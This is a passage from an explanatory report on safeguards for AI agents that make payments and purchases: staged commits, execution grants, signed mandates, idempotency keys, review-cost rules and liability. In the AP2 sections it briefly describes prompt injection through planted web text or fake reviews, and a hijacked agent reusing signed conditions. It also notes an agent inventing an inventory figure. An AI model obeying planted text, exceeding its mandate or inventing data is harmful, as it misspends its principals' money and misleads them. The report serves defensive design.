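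A bigger obstacle is that every system has to support the preparation step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, software outside those services has to release them one after the other. If the second keeps failing, the software can only record that the first went through and alert somebody.

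### Working on a copy and merging it later

Programmers commonly change a separate copy of their code, called a branch, and merge it into the main version after a colleague reviews it. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the data company Bauplan Labs that does the same for a company's data tables. An agent can experiment on a branch, and a person can review the result before it reaches the main version. When a job updates several tables, the system works on a temporary branch and merges all the tables at once, so other users never see a mix of old and new tables.

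Making a branch usually takes under a tenth of a second, because the system doesn't copy the data until something changes. Sheng and colleagues found only about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts. But programs generate Bauplan's tables, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same program at about the same time. A ledger that several clerks edit by hand would probably have more conflicts. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a similar system for that kind of database that merges individual rows instead of whole tables.

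When a job fails, the system keeps its branch so that someone can investigate, but that branch can cause trouble later. Sheng and colleagues used a formal model to search for sequences of allowed steps that lead to bad results, and found one that starts from such a branch. A job updates the first of three tables and then fails. Another agent starts its own work from the leftover branch and later merges it into the main version, which then has one new table and two old ones. The researchers haven't settled on a fix, because banning branches made from other branches would also prevent legitimate uses.

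They also expect review to become the next bottleneck, since agents can create branches much faster than people can check them. If reviewers respond by approving merges without reading them, staging will only delay the damage.

In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent's file changes go into a private copy, and its messages and web requests wait in an "outbox". Before releasing anything, the software checks the task as a whole, including which earlier results each message was based on. Like AARM, it can therefore stop a leak that no single step would reveal, such as when an agent summarises a log containing a secret key and prepares to send the summary to colleagues.

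Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. With no protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the design works as intended but not how it would handle an unfamiliar risk. With Cordon, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6 when every request was approved automatically. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

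Cordon was also better than the version-control program Git at cleaning up after a failed agent. In 15 trials, Cordon left no stray changes, and the work could resume every time. Git's basic restore command left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the work could never resume. A more thorough Git cleanup allowed the work to resume in 12 trials, but it didn't restore changed file permissions.

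After a crash, Cordon's response depends on how far the task had got. If no command had run, it cancels the task. If it was partway through running commands, a person has to inspect the task, because the software can't determine which ones finished. If it was still checking the task, it checks again. If it had already decided to commit, it compares the files with a list it wrote beforehand, then finishes the commit or restores the earlier version. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

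### Sequences with compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem called a sequence of steps with compensation a saga. Each step takes effect immediately, and if a later one fails, the software compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. An agent booking a holiday might reserve a flight and a hotel, fail to find a car, and then cancel the hotel and the flight. It may have to pay a cancellation fee, and it can't take back the confirmation email it has already sent.

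Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often this happens with email. They ran a task that failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a broken tool, and checked whether an email that was no longer valid had gone out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Returning the agent to an earlier point and replaying its steps | 200 |
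| Atomix, which holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded | 0 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails in a control test where the task succeeded. Two older methods did equally well but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The result depends on someone labelling the email tool as irreversible. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. Mistakes like this seem likely in practice, given how much Waghmare and Sufi's own ratings of tools differed from their first draft.

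Holding effects back doesn't solve every problem. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing while an agent handled a shop's customer requests. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%) and the replay method finished 16 (53%), while no other method finished more than 7%. A company relying only on this test could easily choose replay and end up sending its suppliers many invalid emails.

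Compensation can also erase later work, just as restoring a saved file can. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a database table that an agent's tool had created, they also erased a row that another user had since added.

Before compensating or retrying, the software needs to determine what happened. A bank can make a payment even though its reply never arrives, and an agent that detects only a timeout may pay a second time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking the real state of the system before retrying. The payables company's connector could check with the bank whether a payment with that invoice number already exists.

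Many agent designs include no way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse effects on the outside world in even fewer.

### Drafts, delayed release and recall

The payables company can't email a supplier or settle a payment provisionally. It can only hold the email or payment before it goes out, or try to recall it afterwards.

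The simplest way to stop an agent from sending an email is to let it write drafts and have a person send them. If the agent attaches the full ledger to a payment confirmation, that person has a chance to notice before any supplier sees it. But this is a form of dual control, and someone who sends 100 drafts a day will probably stop opening the attachments.

With delayed release, the software queues an email or payment and sends it after a fixed time unless somebody cancels it, so nobody has to approve each one. A delay of length *t* can stop at most the share of mistakes that someone discovers within *t*. Suppose a company made 20 wrong payments in a year and discovered 3 within an hour, 8 within a day and 14 within a week. A one-hour delay would have stopped at most 15% of them, a one-day delay 40% and a one-week delay 70%.

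These figures are probably too optimistic, because people often discover a mistake through its effects. A supplier might call about an unexpected payment, or a clerk might notice that the bank balance is too low. Neither happens while the payment is still in the queue. The company therefore needs to check the queue during the delay, for example by running an overnight search for duplicate invoices and recently changed bank details. Holding an invoice for a day does little harm, since many suppliers allow several weeks for payment, but a warning to customers about an outage is much less useful a day late.

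Delay also doesn't work when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. If the payables agent emails a supplier to confirm a new bank account, it can't hold that email until the payment has succeeded, because the payment depends on the reply. Atomix returns a notice that a held email is in the queue, which is enough if the email is a confirmation but not if the agent needs a reply. The company could split the task in two, so that the agent sends the question first, and the payment stays on hold until the supplier replies.

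Recall is less reliable than delayed release because it starts after the message or payment has been sent. The "undo send" button in many email programs is a delayed release, since the program waits a few seconds before sending. A true email recall usually works only within one organisation and may fail if the recipient has already opened the message. For a payment, the company's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient may have to agree.

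The agent should also leave the actions that are hardest to undo until everything else that could fail has succeeded. The payables agent would email the supplier only after the bank had confirmed the payment, so it would never confirm a payment that the bank had rejected.

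## Keeping an approval valid until the action runs

Holding a payment in a queue overnight gives the company time to find mistakes, but the facts behind its approval may change in the meantime. In the insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent properly approves a $4,800 payout, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, above the $5,000 limit for approval without senior review. Nobody has withdrawn the first approval, so software that checks only for an approval on file will still release the payment.

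### Rechecking an approval before it takes effect

Bhadane and colleagues' remedy is to treat an approval as a record of what somebody decided, and to keep it separate from permission to act now. For the insurance claim, it works like this:

1. When the agent approves the payout, the software records everything the decision relied on. This includes the $4,800 estimate, the $5,000 limit, the version of the rule that sets the limit, the agent's authority and any deadlines.
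2. New events go into a log that nobody can rewrite. When the $7,200 estimate arrives, the software finds that the approval relied on the old estimate and marks the approval as stale.
3. The software applies the rules to the new facts and holds the payment for senior review.
4. Just before the connector sends any payment, it checks with the software that the permission is still current.
5. The software lets no new event into the log between this last check and the sending of the payment.

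Once an approval is stale, it stays stale even if the estimate later returns to $4,800, because an estimate that has changed twice probably deserves another review.

For this claim, the checkpoint would only need to compare the latest estimate with $5,000 just before payment, without using any record of the earlier approval. The record matters more when no number crosses a limit. In Bhadane and colleagues' other example, a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines and approves a property policy, and an inspector then reports a fourth exception. A check that the underwriter has authority and that the approval is on file would still pass. The software can detect that the approval didn't cover the fourth exception only if it has recorded which exceptions the underwriter reviewed.

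The method depends on a complete list of inputs. At the payables company, the manager approved the $12,000 invoice on Monday partly because the goods had arrived, so the warehouse's delivery record has to be on the list. The warehouse also has to record returns promptly. If it enters Tuesday's return on Friday, the return won't stop Wednesday's payment.

### A test with 42 scripted cases

Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without, and replayed them through two versions of the software. One version rechecked approvals as described above, while the other checked each proposal only once.

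Both versions caught the eight failures that already existed when the agent made its proposal. In 15 other cases, the approval became invalid later. The version without rechecks missed all 15, while the one with rechecks held 14 of the actions. It sent the remaining action while the approval was still valid, but the facts changed before the outside system finished, so the software had to compensate for the effect.

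The comparison makes the method look better than the evidence justifies. Software that never rechecks an approval can't detect a stale one, so it was bound to score zero. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before the action could detect many of the same changes, but they didn't test one. They also wrote the cases, the rules and the expected answers, and used scripted proposals instead of a live agent. The results show that the software follows its specification, but not how often approvals become stale in real companies or how many of those the method would catch.

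Rechecking also created more work for people. The software referred 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 without rechecks. The share would presumably be lower in a real company, since nearly two thirds of the test cases contained a failure. The software also unnecessarily held one of the 15 clean cases because the amount had changed, even though it was still within the same limit.

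A company could avoid listing inputs by cancelling an approval whenever anything in the case changes. The researchers tried this too. It found the same 15 stale approvals, but in five extra cases where 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed an approval, it made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals that were still good. The version with listed inputs did neither. But the researchers had chosen those inputs for cases they wrote themselves, and a real company would have to guess which facts matter. Listing too many will cause needless repeat approvals, and listing too few will leave stale approvals in force.

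### Changes between the last check and the action

The insurer can hold back new events during the last check because it controls both the log and the connector. An agent that buys from an online shop has no such control, and the shop may change a price after the agent reads it but before the agent clicks "buy". Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents based on language models. Lilienthal and Hong wrote 66 realistic tasks and combined three defences: rewording the user's request, monitoring what the agent has checked for later changes, and merging separate tools so that less can happen between checking something and acting on it. Together these reduced the rate of such gaps in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five if each task counted once.

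*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only one other paper on this problem. According to the survey, that paper shows that the gap is common across ten open-source agents that control a web browser.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes that, immediately before a browser agent takes each action, software compare the current page with the one the agent used to make its plan. If something relevant has changed, such as a price, an item's availability or a value in a form, the software pauses and notifies the user. This leaves less time for an unnoticed change but doesn't rule one out, because the page could still change between the check and the action. The software also has to ignore irrelevant changes, such as a new advertisement, or it would interrupt the user constantly.

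### Permission for one exact action

An approval can also fail because the action changes while the facts stay the same. If the manager approves a $12,000 payment and the software records only "approved", a hijacked agent could use that approval to pay someone else. An execution grant prevents this by specifying the action in detail. A grant for the machine-part invoice might look like this (the details are invented):

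| Detail in the grant | Example | A payment that the grant doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | The payables company, acting through its payables agent | The same payment by a different agent |
| Target | The supplier's account ending 7714 | $12,000 to a fraudster's account |
| Amount and currency | 12,000 US dollars | 12,000 euros, or $12,500 |
| Expiry | Wednesday at 5 p.m. | The same payment a week later |
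| Number of uses | One | A second payment of the same invoice |

The software puts these details into a standard form and calculates a short code from them, called a hash. Changing any detail, even one digit of the account number, produces a different hash. Before sending a payment, the connector can compare the payment's hash with the one in the grant. If they differ, the payment needs a new approval. Similarly, applying a saved Terraform plan makes only the changes listed in it.

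Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company in Chengdu, China, specify a grant of this kind in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. In their example, a treasury department asks an agent to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient. The agent proposes 7,500. The software checks this against a permanent limit of 10,000 and a current operating limit of 9,000. It also requires evidence that the recipient is on the approved list, that the account has enough money and that the necessary people have approved.

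The software then issues a grant for exactly 7,500. The agent can't use it to send 8,000, even though both limits allow that amount, or to change the recipient. Whoever maintains the operating rules can add restrictions but can't remove the permanent ones.

A grant starts as "issued" and then becomes "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and it can't change back. All of these changes happen in one authoritative record, so if a manager revokes a grant at the same moment as the connector tries to use it, whichever request reaches the record first takes effect. A unique number in the grant wouldn't by itself prevent a second use, because two servers that didn't share a record of used numbers could each accept it.

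Wu and colleagues built a small version of the system. It gave the expected answer in all 34 tests of individual decisions and all 15 tests of faults such as altered, expired, revoked or reused grants. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests to use the same grant were made at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant was made at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no action took effect after a revocation.

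These are useful checks of the logic, but the software kept its grants in one program's memory and carried out only test transfers. A bank with many servers has a harder problem. The researchers say their results don't show that the software is ready for real use. They also say a grant proves neither that the evidence is true nor that every payment has to go through the checkpoint.

The design could also be too strict for a busy company. A grant becomes unusable if any of the recorded evidence or context changes, and in the example the context includes the account ledger's version number. If the payables company copied this, each of its 200 daily payments would change the ledger and invalidate every other outstanding grant on that account. Recording only that the balance covers the payment would be better.

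An exact match alone also wouldn't have stopped the payment for the returned goods. On Wednesday the agent still proposes $12,000 to the same supplier, as the grant specifies. The payment is wrong because a third of the goods have gone back, and the software would catch that only by checking the delivery record again. The company therefore needs to bind the grant to the facts behind the approval as well as to the payment details.

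### Retrying without paying twice

A single-use grant doesn't stop the company from paying twice if the bank's reply gets lost. If the connector then gets a new grant and sends the $12,000 again, the supplier may receive $24,000. Bhadane and colleagues warn that this can happen even if each attempt is properly authorised.

The usual remedy is a unique request number, called an idempotency key. The connector creates the number before its first attempt, saves it and sends it with the payment. The bank stores the number with the result. If it receives the same number again, it returns the earlier result instead of making another payment.

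The number has to identify the payment rather than each attempt to send it. If the connector created a new number after each timeout, the bank would treat each retry as a separate payment. The connector also has to save the number before sending anything, since a crash could otherwise erase it.

The bank has to record the number and make the payment in one indivisible step. Some outside systems can do this, and others can at least reject an out-of-date request. Bhadane and colleagues note that with weaker systems, people discover duplicates only by comparing the records afterwards. With these systems, the connector should look up the first payment before it tries again.

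A retry should also pass the same checks as a first attempt. If the company returns the goods while the connector is waiting for a reply, the approval is stale and the connector shouldn't send the payment again. It still has to find out whether the first payment went through, because the company may need a refund. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for planning the use of agents, recommends checking before launch that retries don't cause duplicate effects. It also recommends keeping records that distinguish what an agent attempted from what took effect.

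The payables company could derive each request number from the supplier's identity and the invoice number. If a supplier re-sends an invoice as a reminder and the agent mistakes it for a new bill, the request number would then match the original one. The company should also keep its own list of request numbers, because the bank may delete old ones before the reminder arrives. It would need a different rule for invoices it pays in instalments.

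### What a shopper signs

Grants work well inside one company, but a shop has no access to a customer's internal approvals. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives the shop and the payment companies signed statements that they can check for themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is taking over its standardisation.

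AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these statements mandates and defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

If the user is present, the merchant signs a final checkout listing the goods and the price. The user then sees it on a trusted screen, authenticates (for example, with a fingerprint), and signs both mandates. No language model may control this screen, so the agent can't show the user one purchase while getting a signature for another.

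The signed payment mandate is much like an execution grant. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires it to state the payee, amount, currency, payment method and a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires the same hash, so an agent can't combine approval of one basket with payment for another. The merchant also compares the mandate with the current basket before taking payment, which should catch any price change since the user signed.

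If the user is absent, there is no final basket to sign. The user instead signs conditions in advance. The examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, and to buy two concert tickets close to the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent first has to repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms this and authenticates. (Earlier versions of AP2 called the signed conditions an Intent Mandate and the approval of a final basket a Cart Mandate.)

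The signed conditions include the agent's public key, so others can check that a later signature came from that agent. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final mandates itself and sends them with the user's conditions. The merchant checks the goods and the seller. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment against conditions such as the payee, the amount and the total budget. A merchant who isn't sure what the user wanted can ask the user to come back and confirm.

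Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* framework makes the same distinction. It is meant to provide "clear proof of authorization, accountability, and recourse" for purchases by agents. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2. According to the project's description, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, a user who is present signs the final basket and payment, and this signature lasts about 15 minutes. A user who will be absent signs conditions and the agent's key, and this authorisation lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.

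Thirty days is long enough for an approval to become stale. A user might sign the conditions for the shoes on the 1st and buy a pair in town on the 10th. If the online price drops on the 20th, the agent's purchase will meet every signed condition even though the user no longer wants the shoes. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish the task.

The agent might also use one set of conditions for several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting them again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The payment company should therefore keep its own record of how often the agent has used the conditions. It needs this record anyway to enforce a total budget or a limit such as one purchase a month.

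### Whether somebody misled the agent

A valid mandate is good evidence that a purchase matches the conditions the user signed, but it provides almost no evidence about whether somebody misled the agent. AP2's specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

In the concert ticket example, AP2's standard conditions cover such things as the item, the seller and the price, but not the distance from a stage. The agent would have to translate "close to the stage" into a list of acceptable tickets before the user signs. If planted text on a website led the agent to treat seats at the back as close to the stage, the list would already be wrong when the user was asked to sign it. The user might notice this on the trusted screen, but only by checking the seat numbers against a map of the venue.

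Once the user has signed a mandate, an attacker can do less damage through prompt injection, even though the mandate doesn't detect the injection. A fake review could still steer the agent towards the worst seller on the approved list, but the agent couldn't pay an unlisted seller or spend more than the limit.

The technology consultancy Thoughtworks similarly reports that researchers testing AP2 manipulated the information behind an agent's purchasing decision. It warns that an attacker could do this while the wallet and signatures work as designed. The resulting payment could pass every conventional check and still go against what the principal wanted.

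The signed records could even make such a purchase harder to dispute. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. That should help a user whose agent bought something outside the signed conditions. But if an attacker steered the agent to a bad purchase that met those conditions, the merchant could point to the user's signature, and the user would need other evidence of the manipulation.

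## Matching controls to harms and weighing the cost of delay

Signed records may help settle who is to blame for a bad purchase, but a company would rather prevent the purchase. None of the four controls works against all six kinds of harm. In this table, "limits it" means the control works against most cases of that harm if the company sets it up well.

| Harm | Exposure cap | Dual control | Step-up authentication | Staged commit |
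|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized act | Limits it: the payment exceeds the cap | Limits it: a manager reviews every large payment | Limits it in part: the phone shows the amount, but the clerk may confirm it anyway | Limits it in part: somebody has to notice the amount in the preview |
| Small acts that add up | Limits it: a running total includes every payment | Does not touch it: each payment looks correct on its own | Does not touch it: the supplier and amounts look normal | Limits it in part: a search of the queue can find duplicates |
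| An irreversible act | Limits it in part: a cap restricts how many can happen | Limits it: an approver can refuse beforehand | Does not touch it: the right person can still send the wrong email | Limits it: people can cancel while the act waits |
| Wrong target | Limits it in part: the wrong supplier gets no more than the cap | Limits it: an approver can compare the payee with the purchase order | Limits it in part: the phone shows the payee, but a similar name looks right | Limits it: the preview names the target |
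| Hijacked agent or session | Limits it in part: a thief can take only so much per day | Limits it: the intruder lacks the approver's login | Limits it in part: it stops an intruder without the clerk's phone, but the clerk may confirm an injected request | Limits it in part: a delay gives people time to discover the theft |
| Out-of-date approval | Does not touch it: the amount hasn't changed | Limits it in part: only if permission lapses when the facts change | Does not touch it: a fresh login doesn't refresh the facts | Limits it in part: a last check can find a change, but waiting makes one more likely |

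A staged commit does more than dual control against small acts that add up, because it lets a reviewer see pending payments together. An approver who opens one $900 payment finds nothing wrong with it, but a program can easily find twenty payments to the same supplier in a queue.

A cap on how many irreversible actions an agent can take helps only if the damage grows with the number of actions. It doesn't help when an agent emails out the full ledger, because one email is enough to expose all of it.

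No control fully limits out-of-date approvals, so the company also needs execution grants and a fresh check of the facts just before release.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of a review, including any delay. A review pays for itself when

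*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1% and *L* is $10,000 (both invented), so the expected loss is $10 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, saves $1.36 per action, and one who catches 89%, like the classifier, saves $8.90.

If a manager costs $60 an hour and spends 33 seconds on a review, the review costs about $0.55. At the testers' catch rate, the review is worthwhile only for payments above about $4,000. If a careful manager caught 76%, as volunteers with the best screen did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, it would be worthwhile for payments above about $730.

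Both thresholds rise if a classifier has already stopped 89% of the bad payments. If the manager catches three quarters of the rest, reviews are worthwhile for payments above about $6,700. If the manager catches only 5% of them, as the testers did, that figure rises to about $97,000, so reviews at this company would almost never be worthwhile. These rates come from coding work and a small experiment, and the real thresholds for invoices could be very different. But the rates suggest the company should find out how careful its manager is before setting the approval threshold.

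False alarms cost money too. The payables agent's average payment is $1,500, so the expected loss per payment is $1.50 if *p* is 0.1%. Suppose it costs $20 to sort out a good payment that the classifier has wrongly held. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier alone would save about $1.40 per payment but cost $1.70 in false alarms. Both stages together would save about $1.25 but cost only $0.08 in false alarms.

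Delay can lose a company money as well as time. If a supplier offers a 2% discount for prompt payment and a review makes the company miss it on a $4,000 invoice, the company loses $80. Most invoices aren't due for weeks and can wait a day without penalty, so the checkpoint should send the urgent ones to the manager first. For an agent that repairs servers during an outage, even a ten-minute delay might do more harm than the mistake a reviewer would catch.

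### Rare, very large losses

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million also has an expected cost of $10 per payment, so the rule would justify the same spending on review. But at 50,000 payments a year, the company would lose $10,000 about once a week, which is expensive but predictable, while it would lose $10 million about once in 20 years, which could bankrupt it.

The company also can't estimate such a small chance from its own records. If none of last year's 50,000 payments caused a huge loss, the true rate could still be as high as 60 in a million (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The expected loss per payment could then be $600 instead of $10.

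For losses of this size, the company should first decide the largest loss it could survive and set its caps below that amount, which doesn't require an estimate of *p*. It can then use the average-based rule to decide which of the remaining payments deserve a review. However, caps only work for losses that can be measured. A dollar cap can't limit the damage from a leaked ledger, so the company should prevent the agent from attaching files.

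### The payables agent's controls in full

The design below is invented, like the rest of the example. The agent has its own login and can propose payments, but it can't approve them, add suppliers or change bank details. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns against letting one agent create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, since finance departments have long kept these duties apart. In this design, a purchasing clerk, who can't release payments, enters a new supplier's bank details after calling the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

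The checkpoint sorts payments by the total the supplier would receive over 24 hours, so an agent can't avoid the manager by splitting a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000.

| | Routine | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to one supplier in 24 hours | Up to $5,000 | Over $5,000, up to $25,000 | Over $25,000, up to $60,000 |
| Payments a day | 195 | 4 | 1 |
| Who approves | Fixed rules and a classifier | The manager, after the same checks | The manager and the finance director separately, after the same checks |
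| What triggers step-up | First payment to a new or changed account | The same | The same, and each approval |
| Delay | Until the next working day | Until the next working day | Two working days |
| Human reviews a day | About 1, when the classifier has doubts | 4 | 2 |

People therefore do about seven reviews a day instead of 200. The manager does six of these, which take a little over three minutes at 33 seconds each. The payables clerk also answers about ten step-up prompts a day for new accounts. The phone calls to new suppliers take the most time, at 50 minutes a day for ten five-minute calls.

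Three caps apply to all tiers: $60,000 in any hour, $320,000 in any 24 hours, and a combined $25,000 a day for suppliers added in the past month. The checkpoint releases nothing at night or at weekends, when nobody would notice a problem. A person uses their own login to pay one supplier anything above $60,000, and a second person approves the payment.

While payments wait in the queue, a program looks for duplicate invoices and recently changed bank details. The manager and the finance director approve the payments on the morning of release. Each approval creates an execution grant, and the checkpoint looks up the delivery record again before using it. After the bank confirms the payment, the agent may send the supplier a standard message with no attachments. Any other email stays a draft until the clerk sends it.

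### How the controls help and hinder each other

The caps limit the losses from the classifier's mistakes. If it misses a bad payment in the routine tier, the supplier involved can get at most $5,000 that day without the manager's approval. The classifier keeps the manager's workload low enough for careful reading. Because of the overnight delay, a clerk who is at lunch when a step-up prompt arrives doesn't hold anything up.

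But the delay conflicts with the hourly cap. If the checkpoint started releasing the whole queue at 10 a.m., it would reach the cap after about 40 average payments. It has to release $300,000 in at least five batches, the last no earlier than 2 p.m. An approval from 9 a.m. could be five hours old by then, which is another reason to check the delivery record at release. The checkpoint should also count payments against the caps when it releases them. If it counted them on approval, a very large payment would use up part of the cap while still waiting.

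At the end of the month, when many invoices fall due, the daily cap may hold up ordinary payments. If the finance director has to raise it every time, he or she may start approving increases without checking them, just as people stop reading permission prompts. Calculating each day's cap from the invoices due, plus a small margin, would be safer. An attacker who could add fake invoices could still raise the cap, so the company also needs a fixed upper limit.

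The controls can also send one person too many requests. If the manager had to answer the ten step-up prompts as well, the six payments that need real thought would be mixed in with ten requests that mostly need just a fingerprint. The manager might then start treating them all the same way.

### Requirements that a program can check

The payables design consists mostly of numerical rules, but companies also want agents to meet vaguer standards. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which requirements software can enforce while an agent acts. Its example is a procurement agent that compares suppliers' quotes and drafts purchase orders.

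| Requirement | How well software can enforce it at runtime | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors get purchase orders | High | Check the vendor against a list |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Hold the purchase until someone approves |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Restrict its credentials in advance and check each tool call |
| The company can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Record actions as they happen and review them later |
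| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design the ranking carefully, audit it, and let people handle exceptions |

The vendor check and the €5,000 rule work well because the software has all the facts before the purchase and can apply a clear test. No such test exists for whether a ranking of suppliers is fair. A program could require the agent to consider at least three quotes, but the agent could pass that check and still favour one supplier for a bad reason. Koch calls a badly placed rule a design failure even if the software executes it correctly.

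To make a requirement precise enough to enforce, Koch writes it as seven items:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

For the approved-vendor rule, *a* is the procurement agent, *x* is creating a purchase order, *r* is the vendor record, and φ is the condition that the vendor is on the approved list. δ is the decision to allow or deny, ε is the signed record of that decision, and *o* is the department responsible for the rule. Trying to write "fair" in the same form is useful because it shows that the word doesn't specify a condition for φ.

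Koch's ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the paper doesn't test the method on real agents. A company could easily disagree with a rating, for instance if its approved-vendor list is badly out of date.

### Harm that builds up from permitted purchases

A purchasing agent can also do harm over months without making a single bad purchase. Suppose it always accepts the cheapest packaging quote, and one supplier is usually slightly cheaper. Over a year, that supplier's share of the company's packaging orders rises from 40% to 90%, and the other suppliers stop bidding. If the main supplier then goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, the company has no other supplier to turn to. An approver checking any one order would have seen an approved vendor and a good price.

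Software can easily calculate a supplier's share of spending, but choosing the limit is harder. Giving a second supplier 30% of a $1 million annual budget, at prices 3% higher, costs an extra $9,000 a year. Whether that is good value depends on how likely the main supplier is to fail and how quickly the company could replace it. A strict cap could also block an urgent order when only one supplier has stock. The company would probably do better to have the software report each supplier's share every month and let a person decide how to respond.

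Mistakes can also build up. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to later orders for far too much or too little stock. Each order is correct given that figure, so checking the orders wouldn't help much, but a regular stock count would.

Several agents together can also take an action that none could take alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent retrieving data, a second preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. The paper recommends testing the whole system as well as recording what each agent may do.

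### Who bears the loss

If a harmful payment gets through, US law often leaves the loss with the customer whose agent made it. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to a law firm's alert on the legal news site Mondaq, it presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent login details, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

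Credit cards give consumers more protection. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a payment by an agent that exceeded its instructions arguably counts as authorised. But the consumer can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The merchant usually bears that loss, and some consumers may dispute charges simply because they dislike what their agent chose.

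The payables company has less protection than a consumer. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders. If a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. An agent that can answer the bank's login challenge can therefore get a bad payment through and leave the company liable for it.

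The company might recover money from the supplier or the agent's provider. According to the alert, no statute settles disputes between users and providers over whether an agent exceeded its authority, so courts would have to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In the alert's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition.

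The card networks have started to set their own rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, a Mondaq alert (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026), reports that Visa released a framework for agentic payments on 18 April 2026. It says a provider that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify each user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells agent software, adds that users must acknowledge their responsibility and that providers must keep order confirmations for 120 days. The newsletter also says that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category specifically for agents.

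Complying with these rules probably protects a provider from network fines, but customers can still sue it for breaking a contract or exceeding its authority. Mastercard has announced a service that gives each agent a credential and enforces spending limits set by the organisation. That may prevent some bad payments, but the announcement doesn't settle who pays for those that get through. Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* reports that a joint system for identifying agents, planned by Ant International, Visa and Mastercard, doesn't settle this either.

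American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, has been blocking agents that use its customers' cards directly, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*.

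For business invoices, PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* describes liability for an authorised agent's mistakes as the next thing payment companies will compete over. Until they settle it, the payables company should negotiate liability in its contract with the agent's provider. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* suggests checking that such contracts also give the company access to the agent's logs, which it may need to prove what it authorised.

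### What Singapore's framework asks for

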